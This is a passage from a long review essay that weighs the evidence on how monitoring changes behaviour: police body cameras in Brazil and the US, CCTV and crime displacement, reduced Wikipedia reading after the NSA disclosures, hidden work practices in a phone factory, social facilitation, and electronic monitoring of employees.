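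The 61 percent estimate is fragile because officers in Santa Catarina seldom used force. Elsewhere in their analysis, Barbosa and colleagues equate a drop of 0.17 percentage points with 46.1 percent of the average, which implies about four uses of force per 1,000 dispatches. At that rate, the dispatches without a camera would have produced only about 20 uses of force in the whole experiment. When they looked only at dispatches with exactly two officers, the estimated fall was still sizable but no longer statistically significant.

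Barbosa and colleagues also found that an index combining force, arrests and charges such as resisting the police fell by 51 percent at dispatches that operators had classed as low-risk. At other dispatches it fell by 9 percent, which was not statistically significant. Cameras may keep a quarrel from becoming a fight, but they seem to do little once people are already injured or armed. The improvement appeared only when the officer wearing the camera held the lowest rank. The researchers think this is because junior officers have more to fear for their careers. But junior officers also followed the recording rules better, so part of the difference may come from more consistent recording.

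### Whether citizens notice

Citizens often seem unaware of the cameras. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most people who had dealt with the police could not remember whether the officer had worn one. They may have noticed at the time and forgotten later, but the finding makes it doubtful that cameras restrain the public much.

An experiment in Miami Beach, Florida, tried to strengthen this link. Lexipol's *Body-Worn Cameras and the ‘Civilizing Effect’* reports that the experiment used data from 2017 and put a conspicuous "VIDEO & AUDIO" sticker on some cameras. *Behind the yellow sticker* reports that researchers randomly assigned police units to wear cameras with or without the sticker for six months. Since both groups wore cameras, the comparison isolates the effect of making them more obvious.

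Force went up when officers wore a yellow sticker drawing attention to their cameras. *Behind the yellow sticker* (2025) reports a larger increase when officers had started the encounter than when they were responding to a call, and concludes that drawing attention to the camera without explaining it can make an encounter worse. Someone stopped on the street may take the sticker as a sign that the officer is gathering evidence against them. The officers also knew about the stickers, so they may have contributed to the change. In Santa Catarina, where officers had instructions to say aloud that they were recording whenever they could, force fell. A warning therefore doesn't always make an encounter worse, and what an officer says about the camera may matter as much as whether people see it.

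### Cameras left off and cameras always on

Two studies in Brazil's largest cities reached opposite conclusions about how officers use cameras they would rather not wear. Magaloni, Melo and Robles (2023), in *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers*, assigned cameras for a year to whole shifts of police units in Rocinha, a favela, or informal settlement, of about 120,000 people in Rio de Janeiro. In a 2015 survey, 61 percent of residents there feared that the police would kill them. Officers nearly always took the cameras but broke the rules by not recording about half of the incidents they registered. Those who said they had injured someone in the past year recorded less than their colleagues.

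Units with cameras answered 43 percent fewer calls from the operations center and 60 percent fewer requests for help in the street, and they carried out 39 percent fewer searches and other encounters on their own initiative. Fewer searches may have relieved residents, who described officers slapping them and pulling their hair, but the unanswered calls did not. Magaloni and colleagues conclude that officers avoided people so that they would not have to record them. One commander had predicted that the cameras would stop officers from doing their job. Officers also said in interviews that they thought headquarters had singled them out for scrutiny.

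The size of this de-policing is uncertain. Units in the study registered only about 300 calls and 80 street requests in more than 11,000 shifts. They also kept the log themselves, so an officer who answered a call but didn't want to film it could leave it out. Some units stayed in the same group throughout, and a new commander merged several others into units that got no cameras, so differences between units may account for part of the result.

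Supervision seems to have made a difference. In weeks when the supervisors also wore cameras, the chance that a unit registered an incident during a shift rose from about 1 percent to 4 percent. Magaloni and colleagues suggest that supervisors who knew they were being recorded too pushed their officers to work. But there were only two supervisors, too few to separate the effect of their cameras from the effects of their personalities or other events in those weeks.

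In São Paulo, officers had much less choice about when to record. From June 2021 the Military Police issued cameras that recorded throughout the shift, and required supervisors to review the footage regularly. In *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence*, Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) compared precincts that received cameras in three waves with precincts still waiting for them. They estimate that cameras reduced police killings by 0.200 per precinct every two months, or 51.8 percent of the starting level of 0.386. The whole decline was in killings of Black people, which fell by 71.8 percent.

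Fagundes and colleagues found no sign that officers did less policing once they had cameras. Officers reported 12.6 percent more incidents, arrests held steady, and reports of domestic violence roughly doubled. Charges of resisting or disobeying the police showed no consistent change, which suggests that officers changed their behavior more than citizens did. Every officer in a precinct got a camera at the same time, so officers with and without cameras did not patrol together, and cameras could affect the comparison group only through neighboring precincts. Excluding areas near precinct boundaries made little difference to the results.

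However, headquarters sent the first cameras to units that had killed more people, rather than assigning them at random. Killings there may have fallen anyway, because unusually high numbers tend to fall by themselves. But Fagundes and colleagues found that before the cameras arrived, killings in those precincts had, if anything, been rising slightly relative to the others. The estimate also depends on how they group the data. When they counted killings by month instead of every two months, the reduction was 36.4 percent and no longer significant by their preferred method.

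Police killings then rose again, by about 154 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025). Tarcísio de Freitas questioned the value of the cameras both while campaigning for governor and in office. Personnel changes and other measures weakened internal oversight, and the police repeatedly refused to give public defenders footage. The reversal fits the idea that officers respond more to the consequences they expect than to the camera itself. But there is no comparison group for these years, and new leaders can make a police force more violent through their orders and tone, whatever happens to the footage. The earlier fall is also hard to attribute to the cameras, because the pandemic had changed how often Brazilians encountered the police.

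### Software that reviews all the footage

Police departments record far more than anyone can watch, so an officer who knows this has little reason to worry that someone will view an encounter that leads to no complaint. The American company Truleo sells software that analyzes the language in every recording and gives the results to officers and their supervisors. Trials of such software test the link between recording and restraint more directly than the earlier studies, because the officers wear cameras throughout and only the review of the recordings changes.

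In Aurora, Colorado, researchers from two South Carolina universities studied AI review of body-camera footage, involving 220 officers, from July to December 2023. Incidents in which officers swore, threatened or insulted people fell by 57 percent, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. The city decided not to renew its $250,000 contract before the results came out. Aurora's police were under a consent decree, a reform agreement that a court can enforce. In a sheriff's office not under such a decree, "highly professional" behavior rose by 82 percent, The Denver Post's *Unprofessionalism declined when Colo. PD used AI to review bodycams* (2024) reports. This meant using appropriate language and explaining actions such as a frisk before taking them.

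Each agency improved on a different measure, so the results are less consistent than they look. The software also produces the scores. Officers get credit for professionalism if they use more than 25 words to explain something, and some told the researchers that they were deliberately playing by its rules, according to Michigan Public (2024). They resemble hospital staff who clean their hands at exactly the moments on the auditor's list. Adams, one of the researchers, wondered whether it matters that an officer has merely worked out what he is supposed to do. It may not matter much to a driver who gets an explanation instead of an insult, but it does matter to anyone using the scores to infer how the officer would treat a driver in ways the software doesn't measure.

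A trial in Arizona that began in 2024 adds stops and citations to the ratings produced by the Truleo software, according to *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology*, an account of the project by its funder, Arnold Ventures. Without measures from outside the software, a trial can show changes in how officers talk but not in how they police.

### What the larger effects have in common

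The amount of recording does not explain which places saw large effects:

| Place | Recording | How cameras were assigned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rialto | All public contacts, by rule | At random, by shift | Force about half as likely |
| Washington | About a video per call or more | At random, by officer | No detectable change |
| Santa Catarina | 24% of dispatches with a camera | At random, by officer and day | Force down 61.2% |
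| Rocinha | Half of registered incidents | Largely at random, by unit and shift | Fewer calls answered |
| São Paulo | Whole shift, by rule | In waves, not at random | Killings down 51.8% |

The 24 percent figure from Santa Catarina overstates how often officers broke the rules, because many dispatches involved no contact with a citizen. Even so, the cameras in Washington recorded plenty of footage and had no effect.

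The starting level of violence seems to matter more. In Santa Catarina, the improvement in encounters was nearly five times as large in areas where officers had used force more often before the experiment. In São Paulo, killings fell by 67.9 percent in areas where they had been common and did not change elsewhere. Fagundes and colleagues also cite an American study by Kim in which the overall 22 percent fall in force was not statistically significant, but the 38 percent fall where officers had initially used more force was. Where officers rarely use force, cameras have little to prevent. But Rocinha had plenty of violence, and the clearest effect there was that officers did less police work.

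The remaining difference is whether officers had reason to expect consequences. São Paulo's supervisors had to review footage, and killings rose again after oversight weakened. In Santa Catarina, the officers who changed were those still building their careers. In Rocinha, only 30 percent of officers said anyone frequently checked how they used their cameras. The Aurora trial fits this pattern for language but not for force. The evidence favors the view that cameras restrain officers who use a lot of force, can't easily avoid recording and believe that someone with power over them will watch the footage.

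This hypothesis is reasonable, but it comes from comparing a handful of places after the results were in. The places differ in country, year, crime, recording rules, supervision and the outcome measured, and with so few of them, almost any of these differences could explain the pattern. Jefferys and colleagues found that researchers rarely checked how departments had put a reform into practice, so for most trials we can't tell how much officers had to fear from their footage. A convincing test would randomly vary the recording rule, or the chance of review, within one violent police force. Magaloni and colleagues tried this in Rocinha, where they told some randomly chosen officers to leave their cameras on for the whole shift. The officers disliked the rule so much, and complied so poorly, that the researchers dropped it halfway through the study.

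## What people avoid, hide or move elsewhere when monitored

A supervisor who looked only at the footage from Rocinha could have mistaken officers who avoided the public for officers who treated people well. Any monitored record can improve this way while conduct stays the same. Suppose the cameras in a car park record 40 break-ins one year and 20 the next. Some of the thieves may have given up, or they may have moved to streets without cameras, which criminologists call displacement. They may also still be stealing from the same car park, dressed in a repair company's overalls so that anyone watching the footage takes them for mechanics.

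The footage shows fewer break-ins in all three cases, and it takes two other sources to tell them apart:

| What the thieves did | Break-ins on camera | Thefts reported by car owners in the car park | Thefts on nearby streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Fewer | Fewer | Same |
| Moved to nearby streets | Fewer | Fewer | More |
| Wore a disguise | Fewer | Same | Same |

People who are monitored may also avoid, move or hide behavior that harms nobody. A couple who used to kiss in their parked car may stop, drive somewhere else or pretend to be reading a map.

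### Cameras in public places

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) sends pictures from video cameras to a private set of screens or recorders. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, reviewed 40 years of research on whether it reduces crime. They pooled 76 evaluations, most of them British or American. Each compared crime before and after the cameras arrived with crime over the same period in an area without them. The review expresses the results as a relative effect size, or RES:

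RES = (crimes before, with cameras × crimes after, without cameras) / (crimes after, with cameras × crimes before, without cameras)

In this formula, "with cameras" means the area that got them. If crime there stays at 100 while crime in the comparison area rises from 100 to 114, the RES is 1.14. The 76 evaluations averaged 1.14 (interval 1.07 to 1.22), which means about 12 percent less crime than there would have been without cameras. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary for British police, puts the reduction at 13 percent. Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV*, give 10.1 percent, but they converted the same ratio differently, so their lower figure isn't new evidence.

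The effect of cameras on crime depends heavily on the place. Crime fell by 37 percent in car parks (eight studies) and by 12 percent in residential areas (16 studies). In city and town centers, 33 studies found no significant effect overall, and three of them found an increase. Cameras reduced vehicle crime and property crime by 14 percent each but had no significant effect on violence. This may be because someone who is drunk and angry is less likely than a car thief to weigh the risk of getting caught.

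The 37 percent figure for car parks may be too high. Cameras combined with several other measures, such as better lighting and fences, reduced crime by 34 percent, but cameras alone had no significant effect. If car parks tended to get new lights along with their cameras, the lights caused some of the reduction. Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime* (2017) reviews seven randomized or natural experiments. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* summarizes Alexandrie's results as reductions of 24 to 28 percent on public streets and in urban subway stations, and none in parking facilities. This is nearly the reverse of what Piza and colleagues found, but seven studies across so many kinds of place are too few to settle the matter.

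Whether anyone is watching the cameras live also seems to matter. Schemes in which operators watched live pictures reduced crime by 15 percent, while schemes that only recorded had no measurable effect (RES 1.02). This fits the evidence from police cameras that people respond to the consequences they expect. But 30 of the 54 actively monitored schemes were British, and no British evaluation tested a scheme that only recorded. Cameras have generally done better in Britain, so something else about the country may explain part of the difference. Live operators also can't always do much about a crime they see. Gaffney and colleagues describe an evaluation of 13 English schemes in which many control rooms had no direct line to the police, so operators had to phone the ordinary emergency number and got no priority.

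Reviewers disagree about how far to trust the 2019 review. The College of Policing considers it systematic enough to rule out most forms of bias, but Gaffney and colleagues rate it "low", partly because it didn't assess the risk of bias in the individual studies. They also point out that the results vary far more from study to study than chance would produce. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular camera will do.

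### Where the crime goes

Displacement can make cameras look effective when they have only moved crime elsewhere. Suppose an area with cameras and a comparison area each start with 100 thefts, and seven thefts then move from the first to the second. The counts are now 93 and 107, which gives an RES of 1.15. This is slightly better than the average in the review, even though the total number of thefts hasn't changed.

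To check whether crime moved elsewhere when cameras were installed, Farrington, Gill and colleagues (2007), in *The effects of closed-circuit television on crime*, collected data for 14 English projects from three kinds of area: the target area with the cameras, an adjacent buffer area and a separate control area. Thefts that moved next door would then appear in the buffer area's figures without distorting the comparison with the control area. Farrington and colleagues found that cameras reduced crime in train station car parks but not in city centers.

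Fifty of the studies in the 2019 review included data on adjacent areas. Only six reported displacement, meaning that crime moved to those areas, while fifteen found that crime fell there too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may stay away from the next street as well because they don't know where the cameras' view ends.

These results make it unlikely that cameras usually push most crime into nearby areas, but they are weaker evidence against displacement in general. If cameras drive 20 thefts a year out of a car park and into a district that already has 400, thefts in the district rise by 5 percent, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. If a thief moves across the city or takes up online fraud, the buffer doesn't capture those crimes. Displacement can also be a brief delay. Operators in the English schemes thought people could easily avoid cameras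 that rotated automatically, since a thief only has to wait until the camera turns away.

Cameras can change what gets into the police figures used in most of these studies, just as they can change what officers report about their own use of force. A camera operator may report a fight that nobody else would have mentioned. The College of Policing notes that people reported more crime, and the police recorded more, in some of the English areas that got cameras. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking residents whether anyone has robbed or attacked them, whether or not they told the police. *Surveillance cameras and crime* reports that the evaluators of the English schemes did this and found no statistically significant change.

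### What people stopped looking up

In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence service. The documents revealed that the NSA was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful conduct because they think someone may be watching. Reading or searching for information about terrorism remained legal, so doing less of it for fear of monitoring would be a chilling effect.

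Avoidance under monitoring is hard to prove because it consists of things people didn't do. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) looked for it in Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. Independent raters had scored how sensitive each term was, for example whether searching for it might interest the government or embarrass the searcher in front of a friend. According to Priceonomics, the terms included some from a Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media, and about 50 fairly neutral ones for comparison.

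Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent after the NSA disclosures. Americans searched less for words that might interest the government, but they didn't cut back on personally sensitive ones such as "escorts", although people in other countries did. This suggests that Americans were worried about the government, not just about privacy. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change "small but definite" and said it was a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

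Google published these figures as each term's share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100. A term's share can fall just because people search more for other things, and the figures don't show how many searches disappeared. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, got round this by using Wikipedia, which publishes the actual number of times people open each article. He took 48 articles that matched the terrorism keywords on the Homeland Security list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and added up their views for each of the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. In slightly simplified form, his equation was:

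views = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. β₁ is the monthly trend beforehand, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop in June 2013, and β₃ is the change in the trend from that point.

The estimated drop was 995,085 views, about a third of the total for May. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), an announcement from the research group where Penney was a fellow, describes the fall as "nearly 30 percent". But Penney's own analysis supports a smaller number. Views of the article on Hamas soared during the Gaza wars of November 2012 and July 2014, reaching 1.2 million in the latter month, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the drop was 24 percent. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15 percent in June 2013, so about 10 percentage points of the drop were specific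 to the terrorism articles.

Penney then narrowed the terrorism group to 30 articles, mainly those that raters considered most sensitive, and compared them with articles that should not have worried anyone:

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on security agencies and related subjects | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% | No |

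Views of 26 very popular articles, including those on Google and *Breaking Bad*, did not change significantly either. Penney concludes that the disclosures affected the terrorism articles but not the others. That conclusion requires the drops to differ, and a significant drop in one group and an insignificant drop in another don't establish that they do. The difference is 24 percentage points when the terrorism articles are compared with the infrastructure articles, but only 7 when they are compared with the security articles. In a version of the analysis that accounts for the similarity in traffic from one month to the next, the drops were 25 percent for terrorism and 7 percent for security, a difference of 18 points.

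The news could also account for part of the drop. Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, near the end of Penney's "before" period. If the attack led people to read about terrorism on Wikipedia, the spring figures were unusually high, and some of the fall in June was only a return to normal. The comparison groups can't rule this out, because a bombing wouldn't lead many people to read an article about bridges. The spikes during the two wars show how large such an effect can be. Removing the Hamas article corrects for those wars but not for the bombing.

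Penney's best reply is that views of the terrorism articles kept falling. Excluding the Hamas article, they had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards. A news story that faded in June doesn't easily explain a decline that lasted until the following summer. However, interest in terrorism could have declined for other reasons during that year, and other researchers found no such lasting effect. Penney cites a study by Sören Preibusch of Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides who is looking at what. People changed their behavior immediately after the disclosures, but the changes faded quickly.

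Even if fear of the NSA caused the whole drop, Wikipedia's figures can't show whether people stopped reading about terrorism (a chilling effect) or read about it somewhere else (displacement). Someone who used to look up "dirty bomb" on Wikipedia may have bought a book or gone to the library. Penney notes that the people in Marthews and Tucker's data may likewise have switched to a search engine they thought the NSA wasn't watching.

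Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He takes this as a sign that monitoring would put people off, because they gave lower scores when he asked whether the subjects were sensitive or could get them into trouble. But 2.62 is on the "unlikely" side of the scale. It fits a modest effect better than a collapse in readership, although what people say they would do online often differs from what they do.

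### Curtains in a phone factory

Factory workers have less room to move elsewhere, so they are more likely to hide what they are doing. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in China. According to HCAMag's *Transparency not as effective as you think*, its identical assembly lines were close together so that managers could see them easily. If workers on one line found a better method, managers could spot it and teach it to the others.

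Bernstein placed five undergraduates on the lines as new employees who lived in the factory's dormitories. An outside researcher would have seen only what the managers saw. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does privacy make us productive?* (2012) reports that workers hid their activities from observers "through codes and other costly means". Some of what they hid was useful, as workers who departed from the standard procedure often improved the plant's productivity, according to an article quoted by Mike McBride Online (2016).

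A worker may hide a shortcut even from a manager who would like to have it, because a manager walking past can't tell at a glance whether an unfamiliar movement is an improvement or a mistake. The worker would have to stop and explain, and she might get a reprimand anyway. It is safer to switch back to the official method whenever a manager comes near, but this slows her down, as does keeping watch for managers and passing warnings along the line.

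Bernstein then ran a field experiment in which curtains hid some of the lines from view. Output rose by as much as 15 percent, according to Thrive Global's *Improving the productivity problem in transparent businesses*. The curtains hid how people worked, but the factory could still count the phones these lines produced. Managers had arranged the floor so they could learn the workers' methods, which had given workers a reason to hide them.

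The curtain may also have raised output by separating a group of workers from the rest of the floor, which could have made it easier for them to cooperate or concentrate. They may have felt singled out because their line had a curtain and others didn't, as people have long said of the women in the Hawthorne test room. Bernstein claims only that privacy can improve performance "under certain conditions". The result could be very different in a factory where workers use their privacy to skip safety checks. Still, the undergraduates saw workers hiding things when managers could see the lines, which supports his explanation.

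Monitored records can omit useful or harmless behavior as well as the bad behavior people usually suspect is missing. In the phone factory, the missing behavior included faster ways to assemble a phone. In Rocinha, it included answering calls for help, and on Wikipedia, if Penney is right, it was reading encyclopedia articles. Someone who treated these records as samples of ordinary conduct could wrongly conclude that the workers preferred the official method and that readers lost interest in terrorism in June 2013.

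## How monitoring changes the quality of work

Being watched can affect a worker who has nothing to hide and isn't trying to impress anyone. When a boss stands behind a typist copying a letter, her heart may beat faster and some of her attention may go to the boss. Both can change how quickly and accurately she types. Psychologists call such changes social facilitation, although they often make performance worse.

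In early studies, spectators improved people's performance on some tasks and harmed it on others. In 1965 the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed a rule that covered both results. As Seitchik and colleagues (2016) summarize it, the presence of other people strengthens a person's dominant response, the one she is most likely to make in that situation. That response is usually correct on an easy or well-practiced task but often wrong on a hard or new one.

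Suppose the typist learned on an American keyboard and borrows a French one, on which A and Q have changed places. When she wants an A, her finger goes to the old position and she types a Q. Zajonc drew on an older theory of learning, in which the strength of a response depends on habit and on a general level of arousal called drive:

strength = drive × habit

Suppose a typist is using an unfamiliar keyboard. Her old habit of reaching for a key's former position has a strength of 5, and her new habit of reaching for the right position has a strength of 3. Her drive multiplies both strengths. With a drive of 1, the old habit is ahead by 2. If an audience raises her drive to 1.5, the strengths become 7.5 and 4.5, so the old habit is ahead by 3 and she makes more mistakes. On her own keyboard, the stronger habit is the correct one, so the same increase in drive helps her.

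### Arousal, judgment or distraction

Zajonc thought the mere presence of another person was enough to raise arousal. Other psychologists attributed the effect to evaluation apprehension, or worry about being judged. On their account, a spectator who can't judge the performance should make no difference. One experiment that pitted well-practiced verbal habits against each other supports this view. An audience strengthened dominant responses, but the mere presence of others did not.

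Zajonc also reported social facilitation in cockroaches, which presumably don't worry about being judged. However, a 2020 replication did not fully reproduce his result, according to *Social Facilitation*, a review from FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research.

A third explanation is distraction. Another person's presence takes up some of the performer's attention, which does little harm to a task she can do almost automatically but more to one that needs her full concentration. Shutting out the distraction may even help with a simple task, by narrowing her attention to the few things that matter.

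These explanations lead to different expectations about cameras. Zajonc's original account depends on another person being in the room, so it gives little reason to expect a camera to have an effect. If the cause is worry about judgment, a camera should affect people when they expect someone to assess the footage. If the cause is distraction, it should affect them for as long as they keep thinking about the camera.

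*Social facilitation* (Bond and Titus, 1983) pooled 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. The presence of others made people faster at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones. Accuracy on simple tasks improved slightly, though this result could disappear if enough studies that found no effect were left unpublished. Arousal rose only when the task was complex, which is hard to reconcile with Zajonc's view that arousal also explains the improvement on simple tasks.

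The effects were small. In a typical experiment, the presence of others accounted for 0.3 to 3 percent of the variation in performance. With two groups of equal size, this means their averages differ by about 0.11 to 0.35 standard deviations. If typists average 60 words a minute with a standard deviation of 10, an audience would change the average by roughly 1 to 3.5 words a minute.

Later work on physical tasks partly supports Zajonc's rule. Van Meurs, Greve and Strauss reviewed 82 studies with 7,008 participants and found that spectators generally improved performance on tasks that depend on physical condition, such as strength or endurance. Results differed for tasks that require coordination under pressure to be quick and precise. *Social Facilitation and Motor Performance*, a thesis that combined 39 studies, found that people performed moderately better on complex tasks when working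 in pairs, although Zajonc's rule predicts harm. People working side by side may compete or copy each other's technique, so results from pairs are a poor guide to the effect of a silent observer.

### Faces under surveillance

Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024), in *Big brother*, tested whether cameras affect how quickly people become aware of a face. They randomly assigned 54 undergraduates, nearly all of them women, to do the task alone, either with or without four cameras pointed at them. Beforehand, they showed the group on camera a live feed of the booth and asked them to sign a form consenting to monitoring.

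Each student looked through mirrors that showed a flickering colored pattern to one eye and a photograph of a face to the other. The pattern hid the face for a few seconds. Once the student could see the face, they pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. When the face looked straight ahead, the watched students took 2.87 seconds on average and the others took 3.65. When it looked away, the averages were 3.16 and 3.93 seconds. The watched students were also more accurate, so they weren't simply guessing sooner.

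To check whether the students had just been trying harder for the cameras, Seymour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 42 new participants and striped patches instead of faces. The two groups' times were almost the same, 3.81 and 3.86 seconds. They conclude that surveillance speeds up the processing of faces specifically, and that a wish to please the experimenter can't explain the result.

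The second experiment is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The interval for the difference between its two groups runs from −0.88 to 0.98 seconds, so cameras could have sped up the detection of stripes by as much as they sped up the detection of faces. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between the two effects is only about 1.4 times its standard error. The paper also mistakenly swaps the sizes of the two groups between the abstract and the methods. Seymour and colleagues write that they excluded students who scored above 39 on a test of anxiety, yet they report an average of 47.9 for both groups, so one of these figures must be wrong. The face result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

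Most of the watched students said they felt only mildly watched, and all of them believed being watched had not affected their performance. If the result holds up, asking people is a poor way to find out whether a camera changed what they did.

### When software monitors employees

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) defines such monitoring as the use of technology to observe, record and analyze information about how employees do their jobs. It includes call recordings, keystroke counts, screenshots and location tracking. The *New York Times* found in 2022 that eight in ten of the largest private employers tracked productivity in some way, as cited by the American research organization Equitable Growth (2024).

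Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 63 studies in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive behavior*. Counterproductive behavior means breaking the employer's rules or working against its interests, for example by damaging equipment or working slowly on purpose. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.10 means monitoring accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in the outcome.

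| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Employers mostly justify monitoring as a way to maintain or improve performance, so the third row weakens their case most. But Siegel and colleagues also estimate that true effects on performance vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, so an average near zero can combine modest gains in some workplaces with modest losses in others. In Bhave (2014), *The Invisible Eye?*, for example, employees handled calls better when assessments were more frequent.

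Laboratory studies found no relationship between monitoring and stress, while field studies found a correlation of 0.16. The task in one of the laboratory studies, putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, may be too short and unimportant to cause stress. But only three of the field studies were experiments. The others compared monitored workers with unmonitored ones or asked workers how much monitoring they experienced. Call centers monitor their staff heavily and may be stressful for other reasons, so some of the correlation may be due to the job rather than the monitoring.

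How employers use the data seems to matter too. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 where it didn't. Job satisfaction was lower where workers received feedback or had performance targets to meet. In an earlier version of their meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), Ravid and colleagues found that workers have more positive attitudes when employers monitor them openly and less invasively.

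### Theft in restaurants

Monitoring produced clearer gains when it targeted one kind of misconduct. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by servers. A server might pocket a customer's cash and then cancel the sale, or move a drink off the bill after the customer had paid for it. The software looked for such patterns and sent managers a weekly report that named the servers. The order in which restaurants got the software depended on where the installation team was traveling, not on how much their staff stole, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting.

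Theft that the software could identify fell by $24 a week per restaurant, or 22 percent. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, perhaps because servers took time to learn what their managers could see. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 percent, and drink sales rose by $927.

Revenue rose by more than a hundred times the fall in detected theft. Servers may have sold more, but they may also have been stealing far more than the software flagged. Their methods of theft removed sales from the records, so recorded revenue would rise when they stopped even if customers ordered as before. Tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from a base of 14.8 percent of the bill, which is some evidence that service improved. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers who lost the income they had made from stealing worked harder for tips.

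Most of the change came from the same people behaving differently. Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but the fall in theft was just as large when Pierce and colleagues compared each server's conduct before and after the installation. In the version published in 2015, they consider further reasons for the higher sales, including that servers may have felt more closely supervised in general. If so, the software also changed work it didn't monitor.

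### What the employer doesn't count

In the restaurants, effort moved from theft to selling, which benefited the owners. It can also move from something useful that nobody counts to something that an employer does count. Suppose an insurance clerk divides an eight-hour day between processing claims (c hours) and tracing customers who have moved (t hours). She chooses the hours that make this payoff as large as possible:

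payoff = a × ln(c) + b × ln(t), where c + t = 8

The weights a and b are how much each task matters to her. The logarithm, ln, means that each additional hour on a task is worth less to her than the one before. She does best by spending 8 × a / (a + b) hours on claims. If the tasks matter equally, she spends four hours on each. If her employer starts counting claims, and this triples the weight she gives them, she spends six hours on claims and two on tracing. The employer's figures show that she processes 50 percent more claims, but not that she traces half as many people.

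Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Employee Surveillance* describes how employees at the insurer MetLife closely followed the rules for paying pensions and failed to pay 13,500 customers. Retirees often move, so some of these customers would have taken more effort to find. The case illustrates the danger of judging work by compliance, but without a comparison group, it doesn't show whether less closely supervised employees would have found the missing customers.

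Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that monitored workers don't usually sacrifice quality for speed. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with both the quantity and the quality of work. However, the quality figure covers only the kinds of quality that somebody measured.

Workers may also feel less responsible for their own conduct when someone else is checking it. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those whose employers monitored them were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. Employers may have introduced monitoring because staff were already breaking rules, so Thiel and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees several tasks and warned half of them about electronic surveillance. All of them then had an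 opportunity to cheat, and those who had been warned were more likely to take it.

The monitored participants more often held the person in charge of surveillance responsible for their own behavior. They cheated less if that person treated them respectfully and paid them the promised reward. This supports the idea that monitoring weakened their sense of responsibility, although resentment could produce a similar pattern. In *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024), performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people.

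These results are consistent with those from the restaurants. Servers had good reason to think managers would find out about a specific kind of theft, and tips gave them an honest way to make up the money. General surveillance may offend people without making them expect to get caught.

### Skilled work on film

A recording of skilled work can misrepresent how well people do it when nobody is filming. If Zajonc's rule applies to cameras, an experienced typist should type a little better on film than she usually does, and a trainee a little worse, so the footage would exaggerate the difference between them.

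Researchers can't tell from speed alone why someone's work has changed. A nurse who expects a supervisor to review the footage may slow down to check a dose twice, and she should then make fewer mistakes than usual. If the camera distracts her from an unfamiliar procedure, she may slow down just as much but make more mistakes. To tell these cases apart, researchers need unobtrusive measures of her usual speed and number of mistakes. Without them, they can't tell whether an extra check on film is part of her normal routine or a response to the camera.

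## Reactivity in ethnography and recorded conversation

Ethnographers spend weeks or years with a group, join in some of what its members do, and write notes. A researcher who works alongside a nurse, for example, can ask her whether she always checks the dose twice. This method, called participant observation, places the observer among the people she studies, so they have to decide how to treat her.

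Zahle doesn't count it as reactivity when people make room for a researcher at the table, because the method can't work unless they let her in. It is reactivity if her hosts then swear less or are more polite to each other than usual.

### What people do with a newcomer

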